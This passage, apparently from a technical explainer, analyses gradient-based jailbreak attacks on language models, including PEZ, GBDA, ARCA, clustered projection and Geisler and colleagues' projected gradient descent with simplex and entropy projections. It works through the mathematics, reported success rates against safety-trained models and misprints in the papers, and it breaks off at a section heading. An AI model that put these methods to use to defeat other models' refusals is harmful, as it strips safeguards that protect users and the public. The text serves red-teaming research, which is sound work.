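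Small steps would project back to the same sentence and leave the attack in a loop. To avoid this, the attack stores every sentence it has already tried. If the projection gives one of these sentences, the attack keeps the unprojected vectors and continues from there, so small steps can accumulate.

The attack cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-2 from 94.8% to 0.4% on news topics and from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp reviews. In one review, changing the score for food from 0 to 1 changed the classifier's label from negative to positive. These results are strong, but the task was much easier than making a model write a chosen response, because the classifiers had at most four labels and any wrong label counted as a success.

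### PEZ

Wen and colleagues proposed a simpler way to let small steps accumulate. Their method, PEZ, keeps a continuous copy $P$ of the prompt's embeddings and never replaces it with the snapped version. At each step it computes the gradient at the snapped prompt and applies it to the copy:

$$P' = \mathrm{Proj}_E(P), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = P - a\, \nabla L(P')$$

In the two-token example with a step size of 0.3, the copy first moves from 0 to 0.3. It still snaps to (0, 0), where the slope is −1, so the next update moves it to 0.6. It then snaps to (1, 0), where the slope is 3, and the following update moves it back to −0.3. PEZ therefore reaches the second token and returns to the first, which is better, while ordinary projection with the same step size would have stayed stuck at the first.

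The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Rounding the weights after every update lacks the convergence guarantees of continuous optimisation, so researchers instead kept a continuous copy of the weights and rounded it only to compute the output.

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes PEZ as a version of projected gradient descent. Unlike the usual loop, PEZ measures the gradient at the projected point but doesn't start the next step there. In that paper's tests, the search ran for 3,000 steps and returned the best prompt found. Returning the best prompt matters because later steps can move away from a good one.

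PEZ has no relaxation gap, since it measures every loss on real tokens. But its gradients still approximate the loss only near those tokens. When its continuous copy of the prompt moves far enough that a different token becomes the nearest, PEZ switches to that token without having measured its loss, and the new token may be worse.

The benefit of the continuous copy was small in Wen and colleagues' language tests. PEZ reached 88.1% on the sentiment task, compared with 88.3% for a method that snaps after every step, and it led by about two percentage points on a news classification task. Wen and colleagues also argue that accumulating gradients makes PEZ less sensitive to the step size. For jailbreaking, however, Geisler and colleagues describe the success of earlier gradient attacks, including PEZ, as negligible.

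### Testing the attacks on solvable problems

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested two text attacks. GBDA, published by Guo and colleagues in 2021, optimises a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position. ARCA, by Jones and colleagues, searches over real tokens. Each attack could use up to 30 tokens to make a model produce one to three tokens of toxic text. ARCA, with its tokens placed after the user's question, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had some. GBDA's rates were 16% on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

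To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, Carlini and colleagues built harmless tests that they knew had solutions. They took short pieces of text from Wikipedia and tried up to a million token sequences in front of each, looking for one that made GPT-2 produce a very rare next token. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", a closing bracket becomes likely. The attack then had to find any sequence that produced the same rare token.

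| Attack | Same number of tokens as the known solution | Ten times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The tests were hard because only about one sequence in a million produced the target token, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the attacks had been designed for easier tasks. But every test had at least one solution, so each failure meant that the attack had failed to find one. The attacks' low success rates on Vicuna therefore do not show that the model was robust.

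Carlini and colleagues' image attacks on MiniGPT-4, which always succeeded, support the same conclusion because MiniGPT-4 uses Vicuna as its language model. The comparison with text attacks is uneven, since the images could change freely, but Vicuna could clearly produce the phrases when the attacker had a continuous input. They conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed, and GCG soon did.

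### Speeding up the nearest-token search

Finding the nearest token means comparing a vector of $d$ numbers with all $V$ embeddings, at a cost of $O(Vd)$ per position. *K-PGD*, an anonymous submission to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reduces this by sorting the vocabulary into clusters beforehand. It scales every embedding to length 1 and groups them into $K$ clusters, each with a centre $c_k$ and a radius $R_k$, the distance from the centre to the farthest member. At each step, the attack compares its vector with the centres, keeps the best $M$ clusters and searches only those. The cost falls to

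$$O\!\left(Kd + \frac{MV}{K}\, d\right).$$

With 50,000 tokens in 500 equal clusters, of which the attack searches five, it makes 500 + 500 = 1,000 comparisons instead of 50,000.

The nearest token may be in a cluster that the attack skipped, so the paper derives a limit on the error. Let $\tilde{u}$ be the attack's vector $u$ scaled to length 1, and score each token by its inner product with $\tilde{u}$. Every token's score lies within $R_k$ of its centre's score. The best skipped token can therefore beat the one found by at most

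$$\varepsilon = \max\Big\{0,\; \max_{k \text{ skipped}} \big(\langle \tilde{u}, c_k \rangle + R_k\big) - \max_{j \text{ kept}} \big(\langle \tilde{u}, c_j \rangle - R_j\big)\Big\}.$$

If the most promising skipped cluster has a centre score of 0.5 and a radius of 0.2, none of its tokens can score above 0.7. If the best kept cluster has a centre score of 0.8 and the same radius, it contains a token that scores at least 0.6. The error is then at most 0.1.

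An exact projection minimises $\lVert z - u \rVert_2^2 / (2a)$ over the tokens $z$. The approximate one comes within

$$\delta = \frac{\lVert u \rVert_2}{a}\, \varepsilon$$

of that minimum, because all tokens have length 1 and only the inner product in the expanded square differs between them. With $\lVert u \rVert_2 = 1.2$ and $a = 0.3$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gives a $\delta$ of 0.4.

The paper uses this certificate to prove a form of convergence, in which the smallest movement between successive inputs approaches zero over many steps, up to a floor set by the average $\delta$. This convergence is a poor guide to whether an attack works, because the stuck attack in the two-token example also satisfies it, with a movement of exactly zero.

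In experiments on GPT-2 text classifiers, the clustered version succeeded more often than exact search in all 11 settings. The table shows four of them.

| $K$ | Success, exact | Success, clustered | Tokens changed, exact | Tokens changed, clustered | Seconds per step, exact | Seconds per step, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.5% | 85.5% | 7.8% | 18.2% | 0.145 | 0.070 |
| 13 | 72.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% | 16.2% | 0.108 | 0.227 |
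| 16 | 84.0% | 93.5% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 0.177 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 93.0% | 96.5% | 18.9% | 14.0% | 1.135 | 1.109 |

Surprisingly, a less accurate projection can make a better attack. One possible reason is that errors help the attack move to a different token when exact projection would return it to the same one. The first row fits this explanation, since the clustered attack changed more than twice as many tokens. But in seven of the 11 settings it changed fewer tokens and still succeeded more often.

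The exact attack uses no clusters, so $K$ should not affect it, yet its success rate rose from 61.5% to 93.0% as $K$ increased. The paper's algorithm also uses $K$ as the maximum number of steps, so the attacks with higher $K$ may have run for longer. The experiments use $2^K$ clusters, which at $K = 16$ is 65,536, more than the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Clustering at that level cannot save comparisons, and the clustered attack was slower in four of the 11 settings. The jump from 61.5% to 85.5% is therefore weak evidence that approximate projection improves an attack.

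The search also adds less computation for large models than the paper suggests. For Llama 2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, an exact search takes about 131 million multiplications per position. A forward pass takes nearly 7 billion per position, and the backward pass adds more.

### Token sequences that text cannot produce

Even a sequence of real tokens may change when it is typed into a chatbot as text. A tokeniser builds tokens by merging shorter pieces of text according to fixed rules. Suppose its vocabulary contains "sun", "flower" and "sunflower", and an attack finds the two-token sequence "sun", "flower". Written out, this is "sunflower", which the tokeniser may encode as one token. The model then receives a different embedding and may respond differently.

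Even when a model wrote the text, its tokens can change when they are converted to text and tokenized again. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hiding watermarks in generated text, cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on Llama 2 7B. Typically fewer than 0.3% of tokens changed, but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one change. The watermarking method checks only that the number of tokens stays the same. An attacker needs a stricter check, because the loss depends on which tokens the model receives.

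Many attack programs check the suffix only on its own. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, instead converts the whole conversation to text and back, because the suffix's first token can merge with the end of the prompt and its last token with the chat template that follows. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, this caught 2% more sequences that were impossible to type than earlier checks did, and it affected 94% of runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the earlier checks were impossible to type.

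Some tokens cannot come from ordinary text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) finds these unreachable tokens by converting each token to text and checking whether the tokeniser turns that text back into the same token. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) explains why testing a token by itself is enough. Merges depend only on the text being merged, so if the rules cannot build a token from its own text, they cannot build it inside a longer passage either. Llama 3's tokeniser is an exception because it can skip the merge rules when a whole chunk of text matches a vocabulary entry, so it can produce some tokens that the rules cannot build. An attacker can remove the remaining unreachable tokens from the vocabulary before starting, but must still check each candidate sequence, because merges between neighbouring tokens depend on the full sequence.

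## How does projection onto the token simplex work?

The 2024 attack by Geisler and colleagues represents each position of the adversarial suffix as a mixture of tokens. Two projections keep the mixtures valid and close to single tokens. Researchers had already used similar relaxations to attack models of graphs, where a link between two points is either present or absent.

Each iteration of the attack has six steps:

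1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixtures.
2. Take a gradient step.
3. Project each mixture back onto the token simplex.
4. Apply the entropy projection, which is meant to concentrate each mixture on fewer tokens.
5. Pick the heaviest token at each position, which gives a real prompt.
6. Compute the loss of the real prompt, and store the prompt if it is the best so far.

The next iteration continues from the mixtures in step 4. The attack returns the best stored prompt at the end.

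### The relaxed prompt

A suffix of $L$ tokens is a table of ones and zeros with $L$ rows and $V$ columns, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The attack replaces it with a table $X$ of weights:

$$X \in [0,1]^{L \times V}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{V} X_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every row } i.$$

Each row is a point on the token simplex, the set of all non-negative weightings of the vocabulary that sum to one. The simplex is a line segment for two tokens and a triangle for three, where the corners are the real tokens and the centre is an equal mixture of all three.

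The attacker's request stays fixed as one-hot rows. For a 20-token suffix and Falcon's vocabulary of about 65,000, the attack adjusts 1.3 million weights. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they take up about five megabytes, so the table itself adds little to the memory the model needs.

In the 2024 experiments, the mixtures started at random. In their 2025 experiments, Geisler and colleagues started from real tokens, with 25 exclamation marks before the request and 25 after it. They also excluded every token containing non-ASCII characters.

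### Finding the nearest mixture

Suppose the vocabulary is "blue", "grey", "green" and "red", and one row has the weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0). The slopes of the loss are (−2, −1, 0.5, 2) and the step size is 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 times each slope gives

$$s = (0.7,\; 0.5,\; 0.05,\; -0.2).$$

This is no longer a valid mixture, because it sums to 1.05 and has a negative weight. The simplex projection finds the closest valid one:

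$$\min_{p} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert p - s \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = 1, \;\; p_i \ge 0.$$

To solve this, attach a multiplier $\psi$ to the condition on the sum and a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ to each condition $p_i \ge 0$. At the minimum,

$$p_i - s_i + \psi - \lambda_i = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_i p_i = 0.$$

If a weight is positive, its $\lambda_i$ must be zero, so $p_i = s_i - \psi$. If a weight is zero, then $s_i - \psi = -\lambda_i$, which is at most zero. One formula covers both cases:

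$$p_i = \max\{s_i - \psi,\; 0\}.$$

The projection therefore subtracts the same threshold $\psi$ from every entry and cuts any negative result to zero. It remains to choose the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. Geisler and colleagues use a method that Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published in 2008. It sorts the entries from largest to smallest, $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_V$. If the largest $\rho$ entries stay positive, they must satisfy $\sum_{j \le \rho} (\mu_j - \psi) = 1$, so

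$$\psi = \frac{1}{\rho} \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{\rho} \mu_j - 1 \Big).$$

The right $\rho$ is the largest $i$ for which $\mu_i$ exceeds the threshold computed from the first $i$ entries. In the example:

| $i$ | $\mu_i$ | Sum of first $i$ entries | Threshold from first $i$ entries | Is $\mu_i$ larger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.083 | No |
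| 4 | −0.2 | 1.05 | 0.0125 | No |

Subtracting the threshold of 0.1 leaves two positive entries, so the row becomes (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), which is 0.25 from $s$. Setting the negative weight to zero and dividing the rest by their sum would give (0.56, 0.40, 0.04, 0), which is slightly farther from $s$, at 0.26.

The 2024 paper misprints the threshold as $\frac{1}{\rho} \sum_{j=1}^{\rho} \mu_j - 1$, without the brackets around $\sum_{j=1}^{\rho} \mu_j - 1$. In the example, this gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and the projected row would be (1.1, 0.9, 0.45, 0.2), which sums to 2.65 instead of 1. The 2025 paper prints the formula correctly. The 2024 paper also requires every weight to be strictly greater than zero, which would rule out the zeros that its algorithm produces.

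Sorting accounts for most of the projection's computation, which grows as $V \log V$ per position. For a vocabulary of 65,000, sorting takes about a million comparisons, far fewer than the billions of operations in a forward pass through a 7-billion-parameter model. On Vicuna 1.3 7B, the attack ran 28.2 iterations per second, compared with 29.3 for GBDA, the earlier attack that optimises a distribution over tokens without these projections.

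### Why weights become exactly zero

Rearranging the test for $\rho$ gives a simple rule for which tokens survive. The token in position $i$ of the sorted list keeps some weight only if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} (\mu_j - \mu_i) < 1.$$

An entry keeps a positive weight only if the amounts by which the larger entries exceed it add up to less than 1. For "green", the total is 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.10, so its weight becomes zero. For "grey", the total is 0.2, so its weight stays positive.

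The projection gives a token nonzero weight only if the larger entries exceed that token's entry by a combined total of less than 1. If the entries are sorted from largest to smallest and each is 0.02 lower than the one before, this total is 0.9 for the tenth token and 1.1 for the eleventh. Ten tokens therefore keep nonzero weight, whether the vocabulary has 50 tokens or 65,000. A larger gradient step usually spreads the entries further apart, so fewer tokens keep nonzero weight.

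Softmax can't produce an exact zero, because $e^x$ is positive for every $x$. For the same $s$, it gives (0.36, 0.30, 0.19, 0.15), so "red" keeps 15% of the weight despite its negative entry. Using softmax instead of the projection after every step would be even worse with a full vocabulary, because a one-hot row over 65,000 tokens would become almost uniform, with only 0.004% of the weight on its heaviest token.

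GBDA avoids that collapse by applying softmax to unrestricted scores, which can grow large enough to give one token nearly all the weight. It then samples mixtures of tokens with the Gumbel-softmax, which brings each sample close to a single token at low temperatures. But Geisler and colleagues point out that this procedure doesn't force the underlying distribution to concentrate on one token. Two samples from it can therefore be close to different tokens.

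*On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs*, which describes an independent implementation of the attack, gives two reasons for choosing the simplex projection over softmax. The projection produces sparse vectors, and it preserves as much of the gradient step as possible because it moves to the nearest valid point.

A token whose weight has been set to zero, such as "red", can regain weight in a later step because the gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. By contrast, a weight of exactly zero would stay at zero under the multiplicative updates in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025).

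*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026), a paper on how models choose their next token, argues that straight-line distance is a poor measure for probabilities. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.01 makes an impossible event possible, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 hardly matters, but Euclidean projection treats the two changes as equally large. The objection has less force here because the rows of $X$ are used only to average embeddings, not to sample tokens. Adding 0.01 to a token's weight moves that average by the same amount whatever its starting value.

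### Concentrating the mixture

The simplex projection can leave a mixture such as (0.6, 0.4) in place indefinitely if that mixture has a low loss. The entropy projection is meant to reduce the relaxation gap by moving the mixture towards a single token. It measures concentration with the Gini index, which is also the Tsallis entropy with parameter 2:

$$G(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

This is the probability that two tokens drawn independently with these weights differ. It is 0 for a real token and $1 - 1/n$ for an even mixture of $n$ tokens. For (0.6, 0.4), it is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48.

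A low index $G$ guarantees that one token has most of the weight. Because the weights sum to one, the sum of their squares, $1 - G$, can't exceed the largest weight. At an index of 0.32, the heaviest token has at least 68% of the weight.

The index also has a geometric meaning. Let $n$ be the number of tokens with positive weight, and let $c$ be the even mixture of those tokens. Expanding the square gives

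$$\lVert p - c \rVert_2^2 = \sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{1}{n} = 1 - G(p) - \frac{1}{n}.$$

All mixtures of these $n$ tokens with a Gini index of $S$ therefore lie at the same distance from the centre,

$$R = \sqrt{1 - S - 1/n},$$

and mixtures with a lower index lie farther out. To reach a target index of $S$, the attack moves the mixture along the line from the centre until it is at distance $R$:

$$p_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{R}{\lVert p - c \rVert_2} (p - c).$$

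In the running example, the mixture (0.6, 0.4) is 0.141 from the centre (0.5, 0.5). For a target Gini index of 0.32, the radius is $\sqrt{1 - 0.32 - 0.5} = 0.424$, three times as far. Tripling the offset from the centre, (0.1, −0.1), gives (0.8, 0.2), whose Gini index is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32.

With more than two tokens, the move can end outside the simplex. From (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with the same target, it gives about (0.79, 0.24, −0.03). The attack then repeats the simplex projection, which gives (0.77, 0.23, 0), with a Gini index of 0.35, slightly above the target. Applying the entropy projection again, with only two tokens left, gives (0.8, 0.2, 0) and reaches the target exactly. Geisler and colleagues accept the inexactness of a single projection because repeated projections eventually reach the target and more sophisticated methods gave no better results.

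Unlike the simplex projection, the entropy projection doesn't always have a unique result. The simplex is convex, so every point has exactly one nearest valid mixture. Requiring a low Gini index excludes the middle of the simplex, which leaves the even mixture (0.5, 0.5) equally close to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The

 formula is undefined in this case because it divides by zero.

A strict target can also leave the attack stuck. Suppose a row has weights (0.8, 0.2) on two tokens, more weight on the second token would lower the loss, and the next step moves the row to (0.69, 0.31). The Gini index is then 0.43, which exceeds the target, so the entropy projection returns the row to (0.8, 0.2). The second token can get the larger weight only if a single step moves more than 0.3 of the weight. Nearest-token projection can get stuck in the same way. This is a good reason to vary the strength of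 the entropy projection during the attack, as Geisler and colleagues do.

### An error in the printed algorithm

In both papers, the entropy projection leaves the mixture $s$ unchanged if $R \ge \lVert s - c \rVert_2$. Otherwise, it moves the mixture to distance $R$ from the centre $c$.

This is backwards, because the printed algorithm prevents mixtures from becoming too concentrated. For a two-token mixture and a target Gini index of 0.32, $R$ is 0.424. The mixture (0.6, 0.4) has a distance of 0.141, so the algorithm leaves it unchanged even though its index is too high. The mixture (0.95, 0.05) is already concentrated, with an index of 0.095 and a distance of 0.636, but the algorithm pulls it inwards to (0.8, 0.2), which raises the index to 0.32.

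The projection's stated purpose is the opposite. The 2024 paper introduces it to counteract the error from the relaxation, and the 2025 paper describes it as keeping the table close to one-hot. To do that, the algorithm should leave a mixture unchanged when its distance from the centre is at least $R$, and push it outwards when the distance is smaller. It should also leave the mixture unchanged when $1 - S - 1/n$ is negative, because a mixture of $n$ tokens then can't have an index as high as $S$.

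The most likely explanation is a misprint that Geisler and colleagues missed when they corrected the threshold formula. The pseudocode alone doesn't show which version ran in the experiments, and the difference affects how to interpret the results. With a target of zero, for example, $R$ is the distance from the centre to a real token. No mixture can be farther from the centre, so the printed version would never change anything.

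*On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs* shows the risk of copying the printed condition. Its text describes the intended rule, which is to apply the projection when a mixture is close to uniform, but its code uses the printed condition. The code also replaces a negative value under the square root with zero. With a target of 0.6, it would therefore turn the mixture (0.6, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5), the least concentrated mixture of the two tokens.

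Even so, the write-up's plots show the average entropy falling during the attack, and the final mixtures were close to single tokens. The gradient steps and simplex projection evidently concentrated the mixtures without a working entropy projection, at least in that example.

### Returning to real tokens

To get a real prompt, the attack takes the token with the largest weight in each row, so (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) becomes "blue". It then converts the tokens to text and back, in case the tokeniser would encode that text differently. Finally, it computes the loss on the resulting tokens, which takes a second forward pass per iteration but no second backward pass.

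The attack chooses its best prompt by the loss on real tokens, so a mixture that stops working when converted to real tokens can waste time but can't make the final prompt look better than it is. But unlike PEZ, which computes its gradient at the real tokens, this attack computes it at the mixture, so the gradient may be a poor guide to improving the real prompt if the relaxation gap is large.

Many iterations don't change the real prompt. In the running example, "blue" has the largest weight (0.5) before the gradient step and still has the largest afterwards. Small changes in weight can build up over many iterations until another token overtakes it, and several positions can switch in the same iteration. This fits the plots in *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs*, where the best real loss falls in occasional steps after long flat stretches, while the relaxed loss fluctuates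 around the real one. Geisler and colleagues also report that finding a better real prompt sometimes takes many iterations.

### Adding and removing tokens

The attack can also adjust the length of the suffix. Each position $i$ gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that controls how far the token there is present. The model uses these numbers in its attention layers, where each position takes a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions. A softmax over attention scores determines the weights in this average. The attack adds

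$$M_{ij} = \log m_i + \log m_j$$

to the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Before the softmax normalises the weights, this multiplies each one by $m_i m_j$. The factor $m_i$ is the same for every $j$, so it cancels as long as it is above zero, and the effect is to scale the influence of token $j$ by $m_j$.

Suppose a position gives equal attention to two tokens, so that each has a weight of 0.5. If the second token has $m = 0.25$, the ratio of their weights changes from 1 : 1 to 1 : 0.25, and the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. When $m = 1$, the logarithm is zero and the token has its normal influence. When $m = 0$, the logarithm is minus infinity and the token disappears from the average.

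The attack updates $m$ by gradient steps and then clips each value to between 0 and 1, just as an image attack clips pixels. It also scales the strength of the entropy projection at position $i$ by $m_i$. Real text cannot contain a token that is 25% present, so variable length adds a second source of relaxation error.

Geisler and colleagues expected variable length to be particularly useful for finding more natural prompts, but their experiments didn't test this. They left variable length out of their 2025 experiments because it would have required changes to each model's code.

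### Step sizes and restarts

The attack uses Adam, a common optimiser that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as those with large ones. The attack then applies the projections to the result.

One extremely large gradient would distort these averages for many iterations. To prevent this, the attack limits the L2 norm of the gradient at each position to 20. If the norm is 50, for example, the attack multiplies the gradient by 0.4, which keeps its direction.

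The learning rate, which sets the size of Adam's steps, rises linearly over the first 100 iterations. It then follows a cosine curve that restarts from the same value every 60 iterations. The published numbers are hard to interpret. The 2025 paper gives a learning rate of 0.11 and a "terminal" rate of 0.325, which would make the rate rise within each cycle, but such schedules normally lower it. If 0.325 is instead a fraction of the starting rate, the rate would fall to about 0.036. *On Implementing Projected Gradient Descent to Attack LLMs* uses 0.325 as the main learning rate.

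The strength of the entropy projection rises and falls with the learning rate and also depends on the difference between the relaxed and real losses. Geisler and colleagues conjecture that the projection is unnecessary when the two losses are close, which makes sense because there is little relaxation gap to remove. They add that it is also unnecessary when the relaxed loss is better, which is harder to justify because a relaxed loss far below the real one is the error the projection is supposed to correct.

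If the best real loss doesn't improve for 100 iterations, the attack restarts from a real prompt. Half the time, it returns to the best prompt it has found for the same request. Otherwise, it copies the adversarial tokens from another request in the same batch, chosen at random with probability proportional to $e^{-\ell / 0.25}$, where $\ell$ is that request's loss. If the only candidates have losses of 0.5 and 1.0, it picks the one with the lower loss 88% of the time.

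The attack can borrow suffixes across requests because it processes many in parallel, 25 at a time in the first experiments. Borrowing can rescue a stuck search, since a suffix that works for one request is often a good starting point for another. But the result for one request can then depend on which others are in the batch.

### How much each part contributes

Geisler and colleagues tested the two optional parts on Vicuna 1.3 7B, using the cross-entropy of an affirmative target:

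| Variable length | Entropy projection | Mean cross-entropy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Yes | No | 0.085 | 0.010 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.078 | 0.009 |

Each addition lowers the loss by 0.007 nats. Together, the two reduce the target's cross-entropy from 0.092 to 0.078, which raises its probability from 91.2% to 92.5%, little more than one percentage point.

Even that gain could be due to chance. If the three averages were independent, the standard error of the difference between the first and last rows would be about 0.017, larger than the difference of 0.014. Comparing the versions request by request might be more precise, because some requests are harder than others for every version of the attack, but the paper reports only the averages. It also doesn't test the entropy projection with a fixed length, the combination that the 2025 experiments used.

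The test was also easy. The simplest version already made the target more than 90% likely, which left little room for improvement. The benefit could be larger on models that resist the attack better. On the other hand, Geisler and colleagues had chosen the attack's settings on this same model by trying 128 random configurations on 50 requests. If they did so with both parts switched on, the comparison would favour the full version.

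The 2025 results confirm that the attack doesn't need variable length. Without it, and using the ordinary affirmative target, the attack still succeeded on more than half of the HarmBench requests for four of the five models.

Geisler and colleagues also counted how many tokens kept nonzero weight after the projections. On Falcon 7B Instruct, the average fell from about 65,000 per position to about 10. This would reduce the number of possible 20-token suffixes from $1.8 \times 10^{96}$ to about $10^{20}$ if the ten tokens at each position stayed the same, but the attack can still bring back any other token. The plotted counts are for a single example prompt.

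The count is a poor measure of how concentrated the mixtures were. Ten equal weights have a Gini index of 0.90, while one weight of 0.91 and nine of 0.01 have one of 0.17. The plot also doesn't separate the effects of the two projections. The simplex projection produces exact zeros by itself, so it may account for most of the narrowing.

The simplex projection probably accounts for more of the attack's success than the optional parts do. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation, and the small effects of the optional parts support this. After 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, the full attack had removed refusal phrases from 87% of responses, compared with 40% for GBDA. The two attacks ran at nearly the same speed, so the difference came from how effective each iteration was.

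However, GBDA also adds random noise to its mixtures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simplex projection. The published tests also didn't switch off Adam, gradient clipping or the restarts. The restarts could matter a good deal because they let each request borrow the best suffixes found for the rest of its batch.

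## What can replace the Euclidean projection?

Euclidean projection corrects the weights after a gradient step has made some of them negative or changed their sum. An attacker can instead use a step that never makes a weight negative, such as exponentiated gradient descent (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1997), and then correct only the sum. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to adversarial suffixes.

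The update multiplies each token's weight $x_i$ by an exponential of its slope $g_i$, then divides by the total. With step size $a$,

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{x_i\, e^{-a g_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{-a g_j}}.$$

Suppose "blue", "grey" and "green" have weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the slopes of the loss are (−2, −1, 0.5) and the step size is 0.1. The three factors are 1.221, 1.105 and 0.951, and multiplying the weights by them gives (0.611, 0.442, 0.095). Dividing these by their sum, 1.148, gives (0.532, 0.385, 0.083). A Euclidean step from the same point would give (0.6, 0.4, 0).

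Biswas and colleagues present this as a way to avoid projection. But dividing by the sum is itself a projection, with KL divergence in place of straight-line distance. Let $s$ be the row before the division, $Z$ its sum and $q = s/Z$. For any valid mixture $p$,

$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{s_i} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} - \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every $p$. The sum before it is the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so $q$ is the nearest valid mixture.

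*Algorithms for Computing the Petz-Augustin Capacity* (2026) gives a single formula for both methods:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{p \in C} \Big\{ g \cdot p + \tfrac{1}{a} D(p, x) \Big\}$$

If $D$ is half the squared distance, this is projected gradient descent. If $D$ is the KL divergence and $C$ is the simplex, it is the multiplicative update.

KL divergence has a theoretical advantage when a row has many weights. For a convex loss with bounded slopes, *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives an error bound proportional to $\sqrt{\log n / t}$ after $t$ steps with $n$ weights. The usual bound for Euclidean projection has $n$ in place of $\log n$. With Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, the first bound is about 56 times smaller, ignoring constants. A language model's loss isn't convex, though, so the bounds are a reason to try the KL update but don't guarantee that it will work better.

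### Tokens that never quite disappear

An exponential is always positive, so a positive weight stays positive after any finite number of updates. In the example, if the slopes stayed the same, "green" would still have 1.3% of the weight after ten steps. Paul and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent under Iterate-Dependent Markov Noise*, note the same property for this whole family of updates.

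A weight of exactly zero stays at zero, so a one-hot row would never change. The attack therefore can't start from real tokens, as the one in Geisler and colleagues' 2025 experiments did. Biswas and colleagues start from 20 random mixtures instead. Computers also round extremely small numbers to zero, and a token can't return once its weight has been rounded to zero.

Even a token with a small positive weight may take many updates to recover. Suppose two tokens have slopes of −1 and 0, and the step size is 0.1. Each multiplicative update raises the ratio of the first weight to the second by a factor of $e^{0.1}$. The first token needs about 138 updates to grow from one millionth to half of the row's weight, and twice as many from one trillionth. With Euclidean projection, each update moves 0.05 of the weight to the first token, so it reaches half in ten updates even from zero. *Spurious Stationarity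 and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms* (2024) describes a similar problem with two variables, in which the multiplicative update can stay near the wrong corner for any number of updates chosen in advance.

Random starts make this less of a concern, because no token begins far behind the others. Biswas and colleagues also combine the update with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1, which changes the logarithm of a weight by about 0.1 per step if its slope stays steady. At that rate, a token that always gains while all the others lose would grow from 1/32,000 to half of the row's total weight in about 52 steps. This is consistent with their loss curves, which level off within 200 steps.

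### What the convergence theorem covers

Biswas and colleagues state that the update converges to a point of zero gradient if the steps are small enough and the loss is smooth, meaning that there is a limit to how fast its slopes can change. They acknowledge that the smoothness condition excludes models with ReLU activations, whose slopes jump, and that the theorem doesn't apply to the Adam version, which is the one they used in their experiments.

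On the first step, Adam divides each slope by its absolute value, so (−2, −1, 0.5) becomes (−1, −1, 1). "Blue" and "grey" then grow by the same factor, although the slope for "blue" is twice as steep.

The theorem also needs to define the end of the search as a point where no move to another valid mixture lowers the loss to first order. Paul and Bhatnagar write this as $g \cdot (y - x) \ge 0$ for every valid $y$. A zero gradient won't work as the definition on the simplex, because if the slopes in the three-token example were the same everywhere, the gradient would never be zero, even though the best mixture would be all "blue". The theorem must also exclude starting points with zeros, since the update leaves a one-hot row unchanged whatever its loss.

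The proof also relies on a result that doesn't cover KL divergence. *An inertial forward-backward algorithm* (Boţ, Csetnek and László, 2014) requires the function that defines the distance to have a gradient that changes at a limited rate. KL divergence comes from $\sum x_i \log x_i$, whose gradient changes at a rate of $1/x_i$. This rate is 32,000 for an even mixture of Llama 2's vocabulary and grows without limit as a weight approaches zero. The result also assumes the Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz property, which limits how flat the loss can be near a critical point. Many smooth models probably have this property, but the theorem being proved doesn't include this assumption.

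The theorem doesn't extend to real text, because even the best mixture can have a large relaxation gap. The attack's results don't depend on the theorem, because the attack, like PGD, tests real tokens at every step and keeps the best prompt.

### A sign that seems to reward spread

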